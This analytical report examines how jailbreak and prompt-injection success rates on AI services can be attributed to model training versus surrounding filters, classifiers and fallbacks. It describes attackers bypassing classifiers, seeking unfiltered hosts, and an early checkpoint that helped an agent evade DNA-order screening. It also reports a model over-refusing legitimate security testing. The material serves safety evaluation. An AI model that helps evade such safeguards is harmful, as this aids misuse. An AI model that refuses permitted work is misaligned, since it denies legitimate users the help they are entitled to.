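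The opposing view is that most people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and those companies can add filters. If so, comparing a filtered closed service with bare open weights exaggerates the difference that most users would notice. McKenzie and colleagues showed that filters can work well with open-weight models, and developers are making filters easier to obtain. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size.

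The weakness of this view is that hosts can add effective filters but may not do so. Agarwal found a host that served Kimi K3 without a filter, and FAR.AI's jailbreaks got past whatever protections DeepSeek had on its own API. One unfiltered host doesn't show that most hosts lack filters, but a tester who assumes good filters needs evidence of them. A fair test of common deployment would sample the main hosts and weight each result by how many people use that host.

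Even then, an average across hosts would describe what ordinary users encounter better than what attackers can find. Suppose ten equally popular hosts offer the same model. Nine have filters that hold the ASR to 5%, and one has no filter and an ASR of 90%. The average is 13.5%, but an attacker who tries them all will find the one at 90%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues similarly that an attacker refused by one closed model will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach.

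Supporters of open weights also argue that such models help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences.

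Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender can benefit from an open-weight model, but neither that single case nor Papadatos's example can establish whether defenders benefit more than attackers overall. The disagreement is mainly about whether to publish weights, and a benefit to defenders wouldn't make a jailbreak any less successful.

In SaferAI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the organisation couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. Defenders sometimes need to reproduce an attack to stop it, and they could meet the same refusals. Tests of hacking requests should therefore include legitimate security work when they measure over-refusal.

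## How can robustness be attributed to the model or to the system around it?

The most direct method is to keep a model's weights fixed, change the safeguards around them and send the same requests each time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test on OpenAI's flagship model. The test revealed a weakness in the model's own refusals that testing the finished product could not have revealed.

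### One checkpoint under several safeguard settings

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. The versions shared one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) but had different safeguards. Some had OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off. One, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biology refusals. The others had the full production safeguards.

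In one of the tests, an agent had to try to get around the screening for dangerous sequences that companies run on orders for custom DNA.

| Version | Model-level refusals | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Early version | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Present | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | Present | On | 100%, through system-level blocks |

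With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release checkpoints, such as GPT-6 Astra's, had refused every request in this test, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only about one in 50. After SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, still without the classifiers.

The production configurations refused every request throughout the assessment, so a tester with access only to the product would have recorded a 100% refusal rate whether the early or the updated version was running behind the classifiers. The two versions would differ only when the classifiers were bypassed or absent. SecureBio points out that an attacker could get past them with a jailbreak, and that a provider may disable them for trusted customers. In either case, the early version would have refused almost nothing. The model was also capable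 of the task, since the railfree version scored 69.8% on it.

The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then went on helping, so the 2.1% doesn't mean that it gave harmful help with the other 97.9%. SecureBio considers this less risky than full compliance, but notes that an attacker could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. The test used plain requests, so a jailbreak might still have worked on the updated version.

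Even with the classifiers off, a refusal can also depend on something outside the weights. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The behaviour is in the weights, but another part of the system turns it on. A tester who sends hundreds of jailbreaks from one account might be flagged and then see stricter refusals than an ordinary user would.

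### Dividing up a gap of 57 points

To explain a gap between two systems, a tester has to vary the model as well as the filter. Suppose testers could run an open-weight model and a closed one, each with and without the closed provider's filter, and got these attack success rates (ASRs):

| | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 60% | 6% |
| Closed model | 30% | 3% |

A typical published test would compare the bare open-weight model with the filtered closed one and report a gap of 60 − 3 = 57 points. The share of that gap attributed to the model depends on whether the tester switches models or adds the filter first.

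| Method | Credit to the model | Credit to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model, then add the filter | 60 − 30 = 30 points | 30 − 3 = 27 points |
| Add the filter, then change the model | 6 − 3 = 3 points | 60 − 6 = 54 points |
| Average of the two orders | 16.5 points | 40.5 points |
| Ratios | 60 / 30 = a factor of 2 | 30 / 3 = a factor of 10 |

The two orders give different results because the protections overlap. Of the 57 points, only the better model removes 3, and only the filter removes 27. Either change would remove the remaining 27, so whichever comes first gets the credit for them. Averaging the two orders splits those 27 points equally. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

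The average is a reasonable convention, but decisions usually depend on one of the other figures. A company running the open-weight model without a filter would lower its ASR by 54 points by adding one. If someone stole the closed model's weights, its ASR under these attacks would rise by 27 points. A company that already has the filter would lower its ASR by only 3 points by switching to the closed model, though that would halve the number of successful attacks.

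Ratios don't depend on the order in this example because the filter lets through one in ten of the attacks that work on each model. In either order, the filter accounts for a factor of 10 and the model for a factor of 2. Their product is 20, the ratio of 60% to 3%. Real layers often fail on some of the same attacks, as the stack success formula allows, and then the ratios also depend on the order. If the filtered closed model had an ASR of 1% instead of 3%, the filter would account for a factor of 10 on the open-weight model and 30 on the closed one. The model would account for a factor of 2 without the filter and 6 with it.

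Even the 30 points credited to the model may have little to do with its training. Suppose the testers built their attacks on the open-weight model and replayed them on the closed one. With the same effort, they then developed new attacks for the bare closed model, and these succeeded 55% of the time. In that case, 25 of the 30 points came from failed transfer and only 5 from greater resistance to attacks made for the model. If the filter still stopped nine in ten of the new attacks, the closed service's ASR would be 5.5%, and attacks also adapted to the filter could raise it.

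Some of these differences are also much harder to detect than others. Telling a 60% jailbreak rate from a 30% one takes about 40 attacks on each system, while telling 6% from 3% takes about 750, assuming independent results, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with 100 harmful goals could therefore detect the difference between the models without a filter but would often miss it with one.

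Outsiders usually have only the 60% and the 3%, so the closed model's bare ASR could be anything from 3% to 100%. If the model is changed first, that change could account for anywhere from −40 to 57 points of the gap. A negative value would mean that the closed model was easier to jailbreak than the open one and the filter more than made up for it.

### Reading block codes and stop reasons

Some services return an error code when a filter blocks a request, or a stop reason when it cuts off an answer. Testers can use these to sort failed attacks into filter blocks and model refusals, much as Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. This takes almost no extra work and no special access, but it shows only which layer acted first, so testers can't tell whether the other layers would also have stopped the attack.

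In the example above, the same closed model and an equally strong filter would produce very different logs depending on where the filter sat. The following figures assume that the layers fail independently:

| Out of 100 attacks on the closed service | Filter checks the prompt | Filter checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the filter | 90 | 27 |
| Refused by the model | 7 | 70 |
| Successful | 3 | 3 |

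The bare model would refuse 70 of the 100 attacks in both cases, but a tester who counted codes would credit most of the protection to the filter in one case and to the model in the other. GPT-6.2 Astra is a real example. Its production configurations refused through system-level blocks, even though the updated model refused every request without them.

Codes also miss safeguards that leave no visible trace. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described limits on the model's usefulness for building frontier language models and said that they "will not be visible to the user". A tester would have attributed any resulting drop in quality to the model. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead.

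Other safeguards act too late to affect a jailbreak test's result. OpenAI, for example, uses offline detection to find abuse afterwards and disrupt it. A test that ends when the answer arrives does not measure the effect of offline detection, even if the provider would have closed a real attacker's account the next day.

Labels that identify the answering model can prevent a more basic error, which is attributing one model's results to another. Anthropic reported such a case in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The test used prompt injections, not jailbreaks, and Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attack success rate listed for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, because Fable's cyber classifier had triggered a fallback. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests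 that Opus answered and on none of the 369 that Fable answered.

These results don't establish that Fable's weights are far more robust than Opus 4.8's, for two reasons. The classifier decided which requests went to which model, so the 369 may have contained weaker attacks. Gray Swan had also trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and then run it unchanged, so the attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 better than the newer Fable. Separating these explanations would require sending the same requests to both models with fallback turned off.

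A stronger version of the attacker produced an even larger difference. The listed ASR was 56.87%, with about 64% of requests going to the fallback, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered directly led to a successful attack. These figures imply that attacks succeeded on almost 90% of the requests that Opus answered.

The blogger paddo (2026) concludes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product. That fits the coding tests, but another of Gray Swan's tests showed no such effect. On a fixed set of prompt injections, attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs with a fallback (0.06%) and four of 5,471 runs without one (0.07%). Fallback can therefore raise a service's ASR, but how much depends on the attacks.

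### Putting one filter on both models

An outsider can't remove a closed provider's filters but can add one to an open-weight model. In the example, a filter that stopped nine in ten otherwise successful attacks would lower the open-weight model's ASR from 60% to 6%. The remaining gap to the closed service's 3% would be 3 points, which is the amount attributed to the closed model when the filter is added first.

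This works only if the tester's filter is as good as the provider's. If it stopped half of the successful attacks, the open-weight model would still have an ASR of 30%, and the tester would credit the closed model with 27 points instead of 3. If it stopped 99%, the ASR would be 0.6%, and the closed model would appear weaker. In both cases the tester would mistake a difference between filters for a difference between models. This mistake is easy to make because McKenzie and colleagues found that filters built from different classifiers varied enormously even when they refused the same share of harmless requests.

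Putting the same filter around both systems leaves the closed service with two filters and the open-weight model with one, so the test is less fair than it looks. If the two filters fail independently, the closed service's ASR would fall from 3% to 0.3%. If they miss the same attacks, it would stay at 3%. The tester can't work out the closed model's bare ASR from either result, so the added filter does little to isolate the model.

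An output filter may also recognise one model's harmful answers more easily than another's, for instance if the filter's training examples came from a related model. Testers can check for this by asking people to label a sample of the answers that the filter passes and blocks for each model. Testing both models with the same filter is most useful for a company that is choosing between them and plans to put its own filter around either one. The company can measure the two finished systems directly and doesn't need to know how much protection the closed provider's filter adds.

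### One model sold under two safeguard settings

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same weights. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An organisation with access to Mythos could send the same attacks to both products, and any difference in attack success rate beyond chance would come from the safeguards. The two tests should take place on the same day, because Anthropic can change a filter without renaming the product.

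The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows how safeguards affect ordinary tasks. The two have the same weights, but Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Paddo quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gap reflects tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The 5.1-point gap therefore measures how much the safeguards lowered Fable's score on legitimate work.

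Paddo considers the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. But if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a gap of 5.1 points falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The better evidence is that Anthropic could see the safeguards intervening. A jailbreak test on the pair should likewise record every intervention along with the two overall rates.

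Mythos has safeguards too, so comparing it with Fable measures only the safeguards that differ. Suppose Fable had an ASR of 3% on hacking requests and Mythos 20%, while the model with no safeguards would have 30%. A tester who assumed Mythos had no safeguards would credit the filters with 17 points instead of 27 and attribute the other 10 to the model's training. In areas such as fraud, where the two products have much the same safeguards, the comparison would reveal almost nothing about how much filters contribute.

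Published comparisons need careful reading, because the two names don't always refer to the products that customers buy. In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic uses "Mythos 5.1" for at least three arrangements:

| Part of the system card | What "Mythos 5.1" means | What "Fable 5.1" means |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | All safeguards off | No results reported |
| Harmful requests | No production safeguards and no system prompt | The website with its system prompt, also without the additional safeguards |
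| Behavioural audit with safeguards on | All classifiers except those for hacking, and no fallback | All classifiers, with fallback |

The filters were off for both, so they cannot explain a difference in the harmful-request results. The main change was the system prompt.

In the behavioural audit, Fable differed from Mythos in having both cyber classifiers and fallback models, which had opposite effects. Mythos did slightly worse on forbidden hacking because it lacked the classifiers. But Fable behaved slightly worse overall because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A layer of the system can therefore make its behaviour worse. The audit scored willingness, so it doesn't account for the fallback models' lower capability.

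If two products did differ only in the filter, an outsider could fill in three of the four cells in the earlier example: the bare open-weight model, the bare closed model and the filtered closed model. Those three are enough to calculate the effect of changing the model first, which is 30 points, and then adding the filter, which is 27. The missing cell is the open-weight model behind the closed provider's filter. Normally only the provider can measure it, but an outsider can approximate it with a similar filter.

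### What access evaluators get

Companies give some outside evaluators more access than customers have. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compiled, partly from a survey, what eight companies had disclosed about external testing. It distinguished three types of access: a standard API with the usual filters, an API with the filters disabled, and a "helpful-only" or base model with no filters and no training to refuse. An evaluator with all three could separate the effect of refusal training from that of the filters, as SecureBio did.

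| Company and model | Access disclosed | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | All three levels | Two to three weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Up to helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Up to helpful-only or base model | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to filters disabled | Three to five weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshots, through an API | Not given |
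| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No external testing mentioned | None mentioned |

These are the highest levels that any evaluator received, so most evaluators may have had less. The missing entries matter less for Meta's and DeepSeek's open-weight models than for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, which outsiders can't run without the system around it.

Even well-connected evaluators often test models in only one safeguard setting. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, and OpenAI kept the API's biology filter off throughout. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise used models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the institute warns that the results don't reflect public deployment. These tests are suitable for measuring what a model can do, but they don't show how much protection the filters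 add.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in a September 2026 system card that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on, because more capable models call for stricter security during testing. The card also describes giving some external evaluators model versions with and without harmlessness training, which could still help isolate the effect of that training. But an evaluator who tested OpenAI's models with filters off and Anthropic's with filters on couldn't fairly compare the results.

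The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supports broader access. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the code commit to giving qualified external evaluators adequate access, for example to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories don't need external evaluators if the model is already proven comparably safe or if they can't find suitable ones after reasonable efforts.

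Companies can also influence which findings become public. OpenAI let evaluators publish tests of a released model without approval, but required approval to publish work done under confidentiality before release. At Google DeepMind, internal experts reviewed the external testers' data and wrote the reports. If companies are more likely to approve favourable results, the published record will make their safeguards look better than they are. SecureBio partly guards against this by disclosing which configurations it could use for each evaluation and saying publicly when it thinks its access was insufficient. Its account of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that unfavourable findings can reach the public, though OpenAI had already supplied an improved version by then.

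### Publishing results before and after safeguards

FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish two sets of results for every advanced model, one from before safeguards are added and one from after. The first shows what the model could do if somebody stole the weights or got past every protection. The second, which includes tests under attack, shows how well the protections work. A model with safeguards can seem safe only because it lacks dangerous knowledge, in which case the same safeguards might fail on a more capable successor.

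FAR.AI illustrated the idea with four closed models from 2024. It measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and recorded how often the model complied.

| Model | Chemistry knowledge | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
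| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Only GPT-4o exceeded both the 60% threshold for knowledge and the 20% threshold for compliance. OpenAI's o1 had similar knowledge but usually refused, so FAR.AI judged that it appeared safe to offer through an API as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure. A compliance rate alone would have put o1 in the same group as Claude and Gemini, although a stolen copy of o1 would have been more dangerous.

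FAR.AI acknowledges that the thresholds are arbitrary and that this was not a formal safety evaluation. It had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so its "before" figures come from questions harmless enough for the finished products to answer. Its "after" figures, like those from other tests of closed services, don't separate the effect of training from the effect of filters.

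One objection to the proposal is that an unprotected model is dangerous to share. FAR.AI wants government institutes to have access under strict security, but every additional copy or account creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. Attackers could also learn from detailed results which layer is weakest. FAR.AI's minimum standard partly addresses this concern because a developer would only have to disclose whether the model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance. That disclosure would help a regulator judge the risk but would be too vague to explain a gap in ASR.

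Another objection is that developers would mostly be testing their own products. A developer could choose weak attacks for the "after" test and report a low ASR. To notice this, readers would need to know the attacks, the judge and the number of tries. Independent testing reduces this problem only if the evaluator has enough time to adapt attacks to each setting.

The proposal's main weakness is that two sets of results are too few to attribute robustness to the model or to the system around it. In SecureBio's DNA-screening test, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had a refusal rate of 0% with every biology safeguard removed and 100% with all of them on. The updated version would have had the same two rates. The difference between the versions appeared only in the test with the model's refusals in place and the classifiers off, where the refusal rate was 2.1% for one version and 100% for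 the other.
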